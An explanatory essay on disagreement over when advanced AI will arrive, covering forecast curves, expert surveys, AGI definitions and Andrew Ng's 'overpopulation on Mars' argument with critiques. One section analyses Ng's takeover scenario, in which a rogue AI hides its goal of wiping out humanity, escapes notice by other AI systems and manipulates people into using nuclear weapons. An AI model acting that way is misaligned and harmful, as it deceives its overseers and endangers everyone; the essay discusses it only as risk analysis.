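# Disagreement among AI researchers about when advanced AI will arrive

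## What a forecast of advanced AI says

AI researchers disagree by decades, and some by centuries, about when machines will match people across most kinds of work. In 2015, Andrew Ng, the founding lead of the Google Brain research team, compared fears about AI to worries about overpopulation on Mars. In 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI systems would probably overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027.

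Researchers use the word "timeline" for a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The two statements above are hard to compare, partly because Ng's remark contained no date. Any forecast date also has a probability, even if the forecaster doesn't state it. Forecasters use the same words for very different machines, and many assume that nothing will interrupt AI research before then.

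### Probabilities over years

A careful forecaster gives the probability that advanced AI will arrive by each of several years. For example, a forecaster writing at the end of 2026 might give artificial general intelligence (AGI, defined for now as AI that matches people) a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2150. Joining these points produces a cumulative distribution, a curve that shows the probability that AGI will have arrived by each year. The curve never falls, because if AGI has arrived by 2045, it has also arrived by 2046. The year when the curve crosses 50%, here 2045, is the median year.

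This forecaster can truthfully tell one journalist that AGI could come soon and another that it may take a century, and the resulting headlines could put her in opposite camps. She gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within four years, which is high for an event of this size. If her curve is a straight line between its last two points, it reaches about 81% in 2126, which leaves a nearly 20% chance that AGI takes more than a hundred years.

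Her median year alone leaves out most of this. Someone who gives 10% by 2040, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2050 has the same median, but thinks arrival by 2030 and a hundred-year wait are both very unlikely. The median can also move without the forecaster changing her mind. Suppose 2030 ends with no AGI and the first forecaster has learned nothing else. She removes the 10% she had placed on the years up to 2030 and scales up the rest to total 100%. Her new median is the year by which she had originally given a 55% chance of arrival (the 10% she removed plus half of the remaining 90%). That is about 2058, thirteen years later than her old median.

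*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) recommends that reports of a survey of many people quote two points on the curve, never the median year alone. It reanalyses data from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts runs among people who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 edition, which had 2,778 respondents. Each person asked a timing question gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the team fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to them. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of the points exactly but usually not the third. Each respondent's curve therefore depends partly on the analyst's choice of distribution, though Adamczewski found that a more flexible curve barely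 changed the combined result.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

The spread of one person's curve measures that person's uncertainty, while the distance between people's curves measures their disagreement. Either can exist without the other. Ten researchers who each give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2045 agree with one another, though all of them are uncertain. If five were instead certain that it would arrive by then and five certain that it wouldn't, they would disagree without any of them being uncertain. The average probability is 50% in both cases, so the average alone can't distinguish them.

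Adamczewski reports uncertainty and disagreement separately for the 2023 survey, pooling its questions about the automation of all tasks and of all occupations. The median expert gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and this 55-year gap reflects uncertainty about the date. The experts also disagreed with each other. A quarter of them gave a chance of 1% or less by 2048, and another quarter gave 60% or more. A chart of the average would not show this disagreement.

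Published charts often add a band around the average opinion to show how precisely the survey measured it. The band narrows as more people answer, and readers can easily mistake it for the spread of opinions. Grace and colleagues point out that their 2023 band is thinner than their 2022 one because the sample was larger, not because respondents agreed more.

### Which machine the date is for

In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that AGI had already arrived (*Transcript for Jensen Huang*). Fridman had defined AGI as an AI system that can start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, a definition he himself called perhaps ridiculous. He asked whether that was five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away. "I think it's now," Huang answered. "I think we've achieved AGI." Huang reasoned that Fridman had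 said a billion but had not said forever, so an AI agent could pass by launching a small app that a few billion people paid fifty cents to use before the business folded. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

A few weeks earlier, Ng had called human-level AI "many decades away" in an interview summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. He meant a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can, such as learning to drive a truck or writing a PhD thesis. Huang's "now" was about a short-lived app, so it is compatible with that machine being a long way off.

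Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that few AI researchers accept Fridman's definition, but they have not agreed on a better one, and companies have added their own. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI instead as the ability to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Ng (2026) complains in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* that businesses promising AGI within a few quarters usually use a much less demanding definition.

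Five definitions matter most for comparing timelines. From the least to the most demanding they run roughly as follows.

1. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is the event in the 2027 forecast. Lifland and colleagues, who write for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, place it at roughly the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI ones than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The standard is extremely high, but it applies to a single profession, and one whose members work mostly at computers.

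2. AGI has a more detailed definition in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it means a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 levels of performance, in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system has to manage this on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, and running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Plumbing and surgery don't count, and a tenth of every desk job can remain out of reach.

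3. AGI in Ng's sense covers any intellectual task that a human can do. He sets no limit on cost, and his benchmark is a skilled human, not an outstanding one. But "any" allows no missing tenth, and learning to drive brings in perception and control in the physical world. The test that Ng proposes is easier than his definition: a judge designs several days of work at a computer, for example training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls. A system could pass that without being able to learn to drive anything.

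4. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the term in ESPAI, requires unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Physical work counts, and so does price.

5. Full automation of labor (FAOL), also from ESPAI, applies the same standard to whole occupations. It arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people.

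The order is not strict. AGI as LEAP defines it could come before SAR, because a system at the level of the 90th-percentile professional might still lose to the best research team in the world. As Grace and colleagues observe, occupations consist largely of tasks, so FAOL should arrive with HLMI or soon after. Yet their respondents' median year for FAOL is about seventy years later than for HLMI. FAOL comes last here because respondents expect it so much later, though nothing in its wording makes it much harder to achieve than HLMI.

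Now suppose two people share a single view of the technology, down to the year. The dates below are invented.

| Milestone | Year on the shared view | Last obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Fridman's test, as Huang read it | 2026 | One app that sells widely for a few months |
| SAR | 2029 | Judgment about which experiments are worth running |
| AGI as LEAP defines it | 2035 | The hardest desk profession, at a tolerable price |
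| AGI as Ng defines it | 2048 | Learning physical skills as readily as a person does |
| HLMI and FAOL | 2065 | Robots cheaper than the last human tradesman |

If a reporter asks one forecaster about superhuman researchers and another about machines that can do everything, their answers will differ by 36 years even though the two forecasters agree.

A forecast may also be about either when a system will first exist or when its effects will appear. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish the first system with a given ability, probably inside the company that built it, from the wide use of such systems and from measurable changes in productivity, jobs or security. Productivity gains from electricity across American manufacturing came two to four decades after its first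 adoption. Software can spread much faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the lag for AI may be shorter. Computer scientists tend to forecast the ability and economists the effects, so a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major impact on labour until 2045 may both be right.

Both ESPAI definitions concern ability alone, and each includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Even specialists can miss this. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, although the survey's wording explicitly rules out that requirement. Some respondents may have made the same mistake, which Grace and colleagues list as a possible reason for the seventy-year gap.

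Differing definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Some ESPAI respondents, all given the same definition of HLMI, estimated the probability that it would arrive within twenty years. In Adamczewski's tabulation, the 15th-percentile answer was 4% and the 85th-percentile answer was 75%. Sarma and colleagues likewise find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

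### Forecasts with conditions

Many timelines are conditional on an assumption. ESPAI asks about HLMI on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", which would exclude, for example, a world war that closed laboratories. The FAOL questions do not state this assumption. The 2027 forecast for SAR assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

To get an overall probability from a forecast that assumes no slowdown, the reader also has to estimate how likely a slowdown is and how likely SAR would be if one happened. Suppose someone gives SAR a 60% chance by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, thinks a deliberate slowdown 30% likely, and gives SAR only a 5% chance in that case. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 44%. This person thinks SAR by the end of 2027 is more likely than not without a slowdown, but slightly less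 likely than not overall. The distinction matters for the 2027 forecast because Lifland and colleagues use the same post to urge a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development. If the companies took that advice and 2027 passed without SAR, the forecast would not have failed. However, somebody would have to judge whether the slowdown was "substantial", and a forecaster whose date had just passed would have an interest in saying that it was.

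LEAP's panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and then the year they would expect this if it happens at all. The median expert answered 80% and 2050, which together imply a 40% chance of agreement by 2050. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional probability must reach 62.5%. It is 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so the median without that condition falls in the late 2050s. This is approximate, since the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person. The forecasts are also for when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after a machine first meets the definition.

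## Andrew Ng's Mars comparison and what he says now

Ng has repeated his Mars comparison many times, and in most versions he was talking about machines that turn evil or become sentient, so it is easy to misread as a forecast that human-level AI is centuries away. He now says AGI is "many decades" away. The comparison is also an argument for not working on a danger while it is still distant, and that argument can be wrong even if his dates are right.

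### The Mars remarks, 2015 to 2017

Ng made the comparison in February 2015, in an interview for *The case against killer robots*, published by Splinter (then called Fusion). He was chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company, and Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had been warning that AI might wipe out humanity. Ng said he saw no realistic path from the software he and his colleagues were writing to software that turns evil. The interviewer asked whether he expected sentient AI in forty years, given steady progress and faster computers. Ng gave no date but said human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas than we have now".

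Ng said he did not work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". In a few hundred years, he said, people may have colonised Mars and pollution may be killing some of them, but it isn't productive to work on that now. He said evil AI might come "hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands of years from now", but that he didn't know.

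In March 2015 Ng gave a keynote at Nvidia's GPU Technology Conference. According to the abstract posted by insideHPC (2015), the talk would separate hype from reality in a field that people had linked to "everything from world peace to evil killer robots". A blog post, *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023), quotes a fuller statement from the same year, in which Ng said, "There's a big difference between intelligence and sentience." He acknowledged that there "could be a race of killer robots in the far future", but said he didn't work on the problem for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars.

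Ng used the line again on 9 March 2016 at the Structure Data conference in San Francisco, a day after a Google system won its first game against a Go champion. Higginbotham (2016) quoted him in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." Ng didn't object to other people forming committees on the subject, but he didn't want to sit on one. Answering the Quora question *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?* that year, Ng (2016) wrote of Mars, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" He now also wrote that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom".

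At Stanford in January 2017, Ng told a business school audience that he saw "no clear path to how AI can become sentient". Lynch (2017) reports him adding that if it ever did, it might take hundreds or thousands of years. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quotes another version from that year, in which Ng concludes that "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out".

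So in these remarks, Ng is talking about evil or sentient AI when he mentions hundreds or thousands of years. But in an undated Stanford News interview, *Stanford's Robot Makers*, he also said it might be "hundreds of years or thousands of years" before AI has general intelligence, and that nobody could see a clear way to get there.

That statement makes a well-known description of Ng fairer. *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) sorts AI thinkers into camps and gives Ng as the first example of the "techno-skeptics", who think superhuman AGI is so hard to build that it won't happen for hundreds of years, and that worrying about it now is therefore silly. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute to reduce risks from advanced AI, supports this classification with Ng's Mars comparison, which on its own gives no date for AGI.

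### Extinction odds and a shorter wait

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many other AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In *Existential Risk?*, Ng (2023) replied that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. Because he respected some of the signatories, he promised to talk to people who disagreed with him and report back.

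Six months later, on 6 December 2023, Ng took part in a US Senate forum on AI risk. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* also lists Bengio; Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and one of the best-known advocates of AI safety research; and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng (2023) wrote that he had spoken with many of the leading voices on the other side of the debate and still saw no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction.

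Ng also offered a number. He broke one scenario, an AI takeover within the next hundred years, into three steps and estimated each.

1. One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity. He gave this less than 1 in 1,000, because today's systems already know that people want them to obey the law and do no harm.
2. The other leading AI systems fail to notice it and raise the alarm. Less than 1 in 100.
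3. The rogue system gains the means to kill every human, for example by manipulating people into using nuclear weapons. Less than 1 in 100.

The product is 1 in 10 million. At that rate, humanity could expect to last about a billion years before this cause ended it. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, and he asked for more rigorous studies of the same kind. He was still confident that the risk was "vanishingly small".

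Multiplying works only if each number assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, and Ng's second and third numbers look too low under that assumption. A system that had adopted such a goal might well hide it, and if companies train their models in similar ways, the other systems might share its fault. Suppose that, once a system has gone rogue, there is a 50% chance that the others miss it and then a 10% chance that it finds the means to achieve its goal. The result is 1 in 20,000, or 500 times Ng's figure. These replacement numbers are invented, and Ng could dispute them, but the result depends heavily on two quantities that nobody has measured. The calculation also covers only one scenario, and the total risk would have to include others.

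In 2015 Ng set aside the danger from AI because it was far away. In 2023 he put the odds of AI killing everyone at almost zero over a century, arguing that AI systems behave well, monitor one another and would struggle to do it. That argument doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, so someone could accept it and still expect AGI next year.

Ng's statements about when AGI will arrive have moved from centuries to decades. In *Don't Believe The Hype!*, Ng (2025) wrote that AI able to do any intellectual task a human can was "still decades away or longer". In the February 2026 interview that PYMNTS summarised, he said "we are closer than before, yet many decades away". He repeated the forecast that summer in an interview covered by the newsletter The AI Corner.

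| When | What Ng was dating | How far off |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | AI that turns evil | Maybe hundreds of years, maybe thousands |
| January 2017 | Sentient AI | Hundreds or thousands of years, if ever |
| Undated Stanford interview | General intelligence | Hundreds or thousands of years |
| November 2025 | AI that can do any intellectual task | Decades or longer |
| February 2026 | The same | Many decades |
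| Summer 2026 | The same | Decades |

Only the Stanford interview and the three later statements are about roughly the same kind of AI, and the interview was vague ("it might be"). A reader can reasonably conclude that Ng's expected wait has become shorter, but not by how much, because "many decades" could mean thirty years or ninety. None of these statements includes a probability, so a reader can't infer from them how surprised Ng would be by AGI in 2035.

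Ng's view of extinction has barely changed. On 8 September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, in a post that reached 150 million views. According to Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, the warning left the public anxious and without advice on what to do. The following week, Ng told Bloomberg TV that warnings of this kind were "much more science fiction than science", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*.

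### The Turing-AGI Test

In January 2026 Ng proposed a way to check whether anyone has built AGI. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if it can pose as a human in a text conversation. Ng objects that this rewards the wrong skill, because programs in the Loebner Prize, a competition that ran the test, had to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges. He also distrusts the fixed sets of questions that companies now use as benchmarks, because developers end up tuning their models to them, at least indirectly, and each set covers only a small part of intelligence.

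His replacement, the Turing-AGI Test, works like a trial period for a remote worker. The test subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and software such as Zoom. A judge designs several days of work and doesn't reveal it in advance. The subject might train for a job and then do it, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

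The design's best feature is that the subject has to learn the job during the test. Ng had written two months earlier that AI systems have only a few inefficient ways to learn from feedback and repeated practice at a particular task. A model that had memorised a great deal but couldn't improve over several days would probably fail.

The proposal leaves open how many jobs a system must try and whether it must succeed at all of them. The organisers could change the verdict by changing the number of jobs. If a system has a 95% chance of matching the human at any one job, and the results are independent, its chance of matching the human at all of them is 77% for five jobs but only 36% for twenty.

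Ng doesn't say in his letter when he expects a machine to pass the test, which makes the test less useful for judging his forecast. Because the test is easier than his definition of AGI, a system could pass it in 2028 and he could still consistently say that AGI was far off.

Ng wants the test partly because he thinks hype about AGI could cause another bubble and another collapse in funding. In earlier decades, inflated expectations led to disappointment, and funding for AI collapsed in what researchers call AI winters. He wrote that it would be "a good thing" if every system failed the test in public.

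### Why he expects a long wait

Ng's technical reason has been fairly constant. He says people learn new things from very little experience, while machines need far more. In the February 2015 interview, he gave the example of translation between English and Chinese. Software had by then processed nearly all the parallel text in the two languages, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but still translated much worse than a person who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that the human learning algorithm must be very different.

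In September 2015, Ng told Fortune that nearly all the recent progress came from supervised learning, in which a system learns to map inputs to outputs from many examples of correct pairs. Humans also learn in many other ways, such as by observing the world and finding patterns that no one has labelled. Ng said researchers "just haven't figured out the right ideas yet" for these other kinds of learning.

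By November 2025 Ng was using AI every day to build things he couldn't have built a year earlier, but he would not trust a leading language model on its own to prioritise his calendar, screen job applicants or order his lunch. One of his teams had built a decent screening tool, but only after a lot of custom work. Companies give such tasks to junior staff, who learn them without an engineering team's help. A month later, *Andrew Ng Joins Ongoing Row on AGI, Calls it 'Limited'* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that he had also pointed to the complexity of the recipes for training models. If progress depends on so much manual work, AGI may need a method that nobody has found.

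In the summer 2026 interview, he said an AGI system could write a PhD thesis after the equivalent of five years' study, or learn to drive a truck through unfamiliar rainforest after tens of minutes of practice. He expects it to take decades before AI can do all the tasks like these that it can't do now. He added that people have a "massive context advantage". An employee knows what the manager cares about and saw the customer look disappointed, but the model has none of that information.

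This is a serious argument, and its best point is that the same weakness appears in very different systems in 2015 and 2026. But the translation example also counts against Ng. Developers have greatly improved machine translation since 2015 through better architectures and much more data and computing power, without first making machines learn as efficiently as people do. A machine that learns inefficiently can still become very capable if someone pays for enough training. Such a machine would not meet Ng's definition of AGI, which includes learning quickly, but his argument is weaker for definitions that require only good work at a tolerable price.

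In the 2016 Quora answer, Ng also wrote that everyone in his field hoped for a breakthrough beyond supervised learning, but "none of us can predict when there will be one". If AGI needs a new idea and nobody can predict when it will come, forecasts should spread probability widely, across early dates as well as late ones.

### Who gains from fear

Ng also explains why so many people say the opposite. In his Senate statement, he describes three groups that stand to gain from fear of AI. Large companies would rather not compete with open-source software, which anyone can use and modify, and licensing rules or heavy reporting duties would "pull up the ladder" behind them. Non-profits can raise money to fight the dangers they describe, and individuals gain visibility and speaking fees. He accepts that some of these people are sincere.

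The argument is most specific about companies. Training a leading model costs billions of dollars, and a rival that gives away a nearly equal model destroys much of that investment's value. If the public comes to see open models as dangerous, governments may restrict them, which would help the incumbents keep their customers. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gets the rules that suit it. The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026) reports that Ng blames a "handful" of large labs. He also sees a motive behind optimistic claims. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once attached financial consequences to declaring AGI, which gave both companies a reason to care how easily the definition of AGI could be met.

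The events of September 2026 fit this account badly. Ng told Bloomberg that the industry was again stoking fear for publicity and to shape regulation. But the wave of warnings began when an employee resigned and accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, which is hard to explain as publicity for the company. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, looked into the posts that followed and found imitation, not coordination. Ng has interests too, since his companies build products with AI and benefit from cheap open models and light regulation, but neither his motives nor the industry's show whose claims are true.

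### The Mars argument

Put as an argument, the comparison has three premises:

- The danger is far off.
- Nobody knows how to work on it productively yet.
- Nearer harms, such as job loss, need the effort.

The conclusion is that researchers and governments should deal with the danger later. Each premise has some support, but the conclusion depends more on some than on others. Ng's later statements weaken two of the premises.

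### The danger is far off

Even if this is probably true, whether people can wait depends on how long the preparation takes and how likely an early arrival is.

Someone might be 90% sure that human-level AI is centuries away and 10% sure that it will arrive within 15 years. If she spreads the 90% evenly between 200 and 500 years from now and the 10% evenly over the next 15 years, her median is about 333 years away, and she could truthfully say that she expects AI in the 24th century. But if making such a system safe takes 15 years, then even if the work starts today, there is a 10% chance that AI arrives before the work is finished. Moving the later dates out to 3,000 years would make her median much later without changing that 10% chance.

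The example shows that a distant median doesn't make the problem safe to ignore. It doesn't yet show that starting today helps, since a project that takes the full 15 years comes too late in every case where AI arrives early. An early start helps when the work is shorter, or when half-finished work is still useful. If the project takes five years, the chance of finishing too late depends on when it begins:

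| Start | Chance that AI arrives first |
|---|---|
| Today | 3.3% |
| In 5 years | 6.7% |
| In 10 years or later | 10% |

For the first ten years, each year of delay adds two-thirds of a percentage point. (The last row holds for any start that leaves time to finish before year 200.)

A commenter in a 2015 forum discussion of Ng's interview, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, similarly described the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group, as arguing that "uncertainty means we should not be confident we have all the time we need", without claiming to know that AI would come soon. Russell and the governance researcher Allan Dafoe made the point about surveys in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had asked AI experts when superintelligence would arrive, and described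 the answer "more than 25 years" as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Dafoe and Russell asked whether people should ignore a catastrophe because most experts think it is more than 25 years away.

Russell also answers the Mars comparison with a different one in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article adapted from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In his version, humanity is working on a plan to move to Mars, and nobody has considered what people will breathe when they arrive.

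This changes Ng's picture in two ways. Many companies are spending heavily to build human-level AI, whereas nobody is trying to overpopulate Mars. Overpopulation would also develop slowly enough for the colonists to see it and respond, but a lack of air would kill them on the first day. The underlying disagreement is about whether AI is more like overpopulation or a lack of air. Engineers can fix dangerous systems as they appear if the first ones are weak and obvious, but if there is no recovering from the first serious failure, the safety work has to be done beforehand.

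Someone who favors waiting can answer that there will be a warning. If the woman in the example could count on five years' notice, she could safely delay a five-year project until the notice came. Ng made this kind of argument about AI and biological weapons in his Senate statement. He expects drug companies to be producing many new cures quickly and cheaply before a poorly funded terrorist could use AI to design a dangerous organism, and governments would notice the new cures. He offers no similar signal for AGI, and his remark that nobody can predict the next breakthrough suggests that AGI might arrive without one.

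In an essay for Scientific American, Russell gives a historical example of a breakthrough that came without a clear signal. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Expert confidence can go out of date that quickly, but the first nuclear weapon was still twelve years away, so anyone who understood Szilard's idea had some warning. Tegmark also uses nuclear history in Pogue's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. He says it would have been hard to explain the danger of nuclear weapons to anyone in 1925, and that people should think now about what they fear from AI because it might exist in 20, 50 or 100 years.

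Ng's best answer is to question the danger rather than the date. According to TIME, Russell has compared humanity to someone who gets an email from a superior alien civilisation saying it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and who sends back an out-of-office reply. In his Senate statement, Ng said he can't prove that AI won't kill everyone, just as he can't prove that radio signals from Earth won't lead aliens to come here and kill everyone. Russell's comparison assumes that the aliens are coming, whereas Ng's involves only a bare possibility, which is no reason for anyone to reorganise their life.

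The date matters much less to this dispute than the Mars comparison suggests. The lead-time example is consistent with both men's views. Starting a five-year project today leaves a 3.3% chance of being late. If being late brings a 10% chance of disaster, the overall risk is about 1 in 300, which few people would accept for an aeroplane. But hardly anyone should care if the chance of disaster from being late is one in a million, which is closer to Ng's view, even if AI is expected next year.

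### Nobody can work on it productively yet

In 2015 this was the most defensible premise, because researchers were worrying about machines that did not exist, built by methods nobody had invented. In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a review of *Life 3.0*, the economist Robin Hanson argues more generally that technology has mostly advanced gradually. It has therefore usually made sense to wait for concrete problems and then work to prevent others like them. People who try to solve a problem too early may solve the wrong one.

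In January 2015, a month before Ng's interview, Tegmark and Russell brought leading AI researchers to a conference in Puerto Rico. It produced a detailed list of research topics and an open letter that eventually gathered more than 8,000 signatures. Ng could fairly have doubted that work on any of these topics would prove useful, but the list shows that many of his colleagues thought they knew where to start.

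The premise that people cannot yet work productively on the danger has since become harder to defend, and Ng himself supplies some of the reasons. In his Senate statement, he asks Congress to fund agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology so that their staff can list the steps to each catastrophe and estimate the odds. That is modest but productive work on the danger. He also gave the first step of his takeover scenario a chance of less than 1 in 1,000, partly because current AI is good at avoiding accidental harm. For this he cited the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who credit alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. If that effort has made AI safer, people were able to work on the problem before AGI arrived.

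Hanson recommends waiting until there are concrete problems to study. Researchers can now run experiments on language models, which Ng uses every day, so Hanson's advice is also less of a reason to wait. The results may not carry over to AGI if it needs a very different method, as Ng expects. That is a reason to doubt some of the research, but not to forgo all of it.

### Nearer harms need the effort

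From 2015 to 2017 Ng nearly always named job loss as the problem that deserved attention. He thought AI might displace workers much faster than machines had displaced farm workers. At Structure Data in 2016 he predicted that AI would "replace jobs in the next couple of years" and suggested that governments pay unemployed people to study. In 2017 he accused the industry of using talk of evil AI to whitewash the much more serious issue of jobs.

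He has since become less worried about jobs. In June 2023 he still counted job displacement among AI's real risks. In The Wall Street Journal's *Andrew Ng on AI's Potential Effect on the Labor Force*, an undated interview, he said that some jobs would be lost but that "it may not be as bad as people are worried right now". By the summer of 2026 he was saying that AI could do 30 to 40% of the work in many jobs, that this raises the value of the work people still do, and that good software engineers were busier than ever. He may be right, but then the main harm that was supposed to deserve more of everyone's effort is, by his own account, smaller than he used to think.

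Ng now puts more weight on the harm done by fear of AI. When Tegmark spoke to him at a conference in Boston, Ng said that concern about the risks might do damage by distracting people and holding the field back. His letter in The Batch, *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, argues that talk of extinction is scaring young people away from the field. The Senate statement adds that Congress and the White House have limited time for AI and may spend it on the wrong things. It also argues that AI could help with other dangers, such as pandemics and climate change, so delaying it would lead to more deaths.

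The strength of this argument depends on who would have to give something up. The people who could design retraining programmes are mostly not the people who could study how an AI system behaves, so research on one need not slow the other. Ng seemed to accept that in 2016, when he had no objection to committees as long as he wasn't on them. His argument is much stronger when applied to lawmakers, whose attention is limited, and stronger still against proposals to slow AI development, which would delay the benefits for everybody. In 2023 he and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against one such proposal in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. Russell's reply about Mars supports working out what to breathe there, but cancelling or postponing the trip would need a further argument about how dangerous the journey is and how long the preparations will take.

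## Other researchers who expect decades or longer

Ng thinks human-level AI is decades away and will require ideas nobody has had yet. These are separate beliefs, but press reports often combine them. Some researchers think AGI is generations away, while others expect it in a decade or somewhat longer. A third group says language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, are the wrong way to build it. That claim is compatible with any date, and some of the best-known critics of language models expect AGI fairly soon.

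### Generations away

For *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), the writer Martin Ford interviewed 23 leading figures in AI and asked each for the year by which human-level AI would have at least a 50% chance of existing. Eighteen gave a year and five declined. Only two let him print their names with their dates, and those two gave the earliest and latest answers. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist and a director of engineering at Google, said 2029, and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, said 2200. Luckbox's *When Will Science Achieve AI* gives the average as 2099.

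Even without Brooks's guess, the other 17 average about 2093. But Ford called the survey "very informal", and many of his interviewees said the number of hurdles ahead was unknown. Those who declined to guess may have been the least certain, in which case the published list understates the group's uncertainty. The guesses also predate ChatGPT by four years, and at least two interviewees, Hinton and Bengio, have since said they expect human-level AI much sooner than they used to.

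Brooks has changed his view much less. In 2018 he answered Kurzweil's date with "Nonsense", according to Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018), and said that machines would be only as smart as a mouse by that date. That January he had published dated predictions, which he promised to review every year until 2050. The dates in his July 2026 review are unchanged. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he still expects no AI system with a continuing existence at the level of a mouse before 2030, no robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048, and no robot that understands people as well as a six-year-old does until after 2050. These are lower limits, so they are equally consistent with a median estimate of 2060 or 2200.

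His main argument is historical. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, an essay from August 2026, describes four processes that people confuse:

- A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer.
- Hype can appear within a year. In mid-2025 no bus in San Francisco carried an advertisement for AI agents, and a year later he had trouble finding an AI advertisement about anything else.
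- Mass adoption typically takes 20 years or more for software, and longer for hardware.
- Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of use at scale.

New technologies take longer to spread than observers expect, because improvements arrive every six months or so once an idea works in the laboratory, and observers assume that the later stages will move at the same pace. Brooks has seen this with self-driving cars. He heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987 and rode in one of Google's in 2012. Waymo, the successor to Google's project, now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars.

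Most of this history concerns what happens after a machine exists. If a laboratory built human-level AI in 2035 and the economy took until 2085 to change, all of Brooks's examples would still hold. Only the first process limits when the machine could arrive, and its length depends on the starting date chosen. Brooks counts about sixty years of research behind language models. But the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design they use, appeared in June 2017, about six years before 2023, when Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, says language models were generally accepted as the next big thing. Brooks correctly predicted in 2018 that the key paper for the next big thing was already out, even though he didn't know which one it was, and the key paper for AGI could be out now too.

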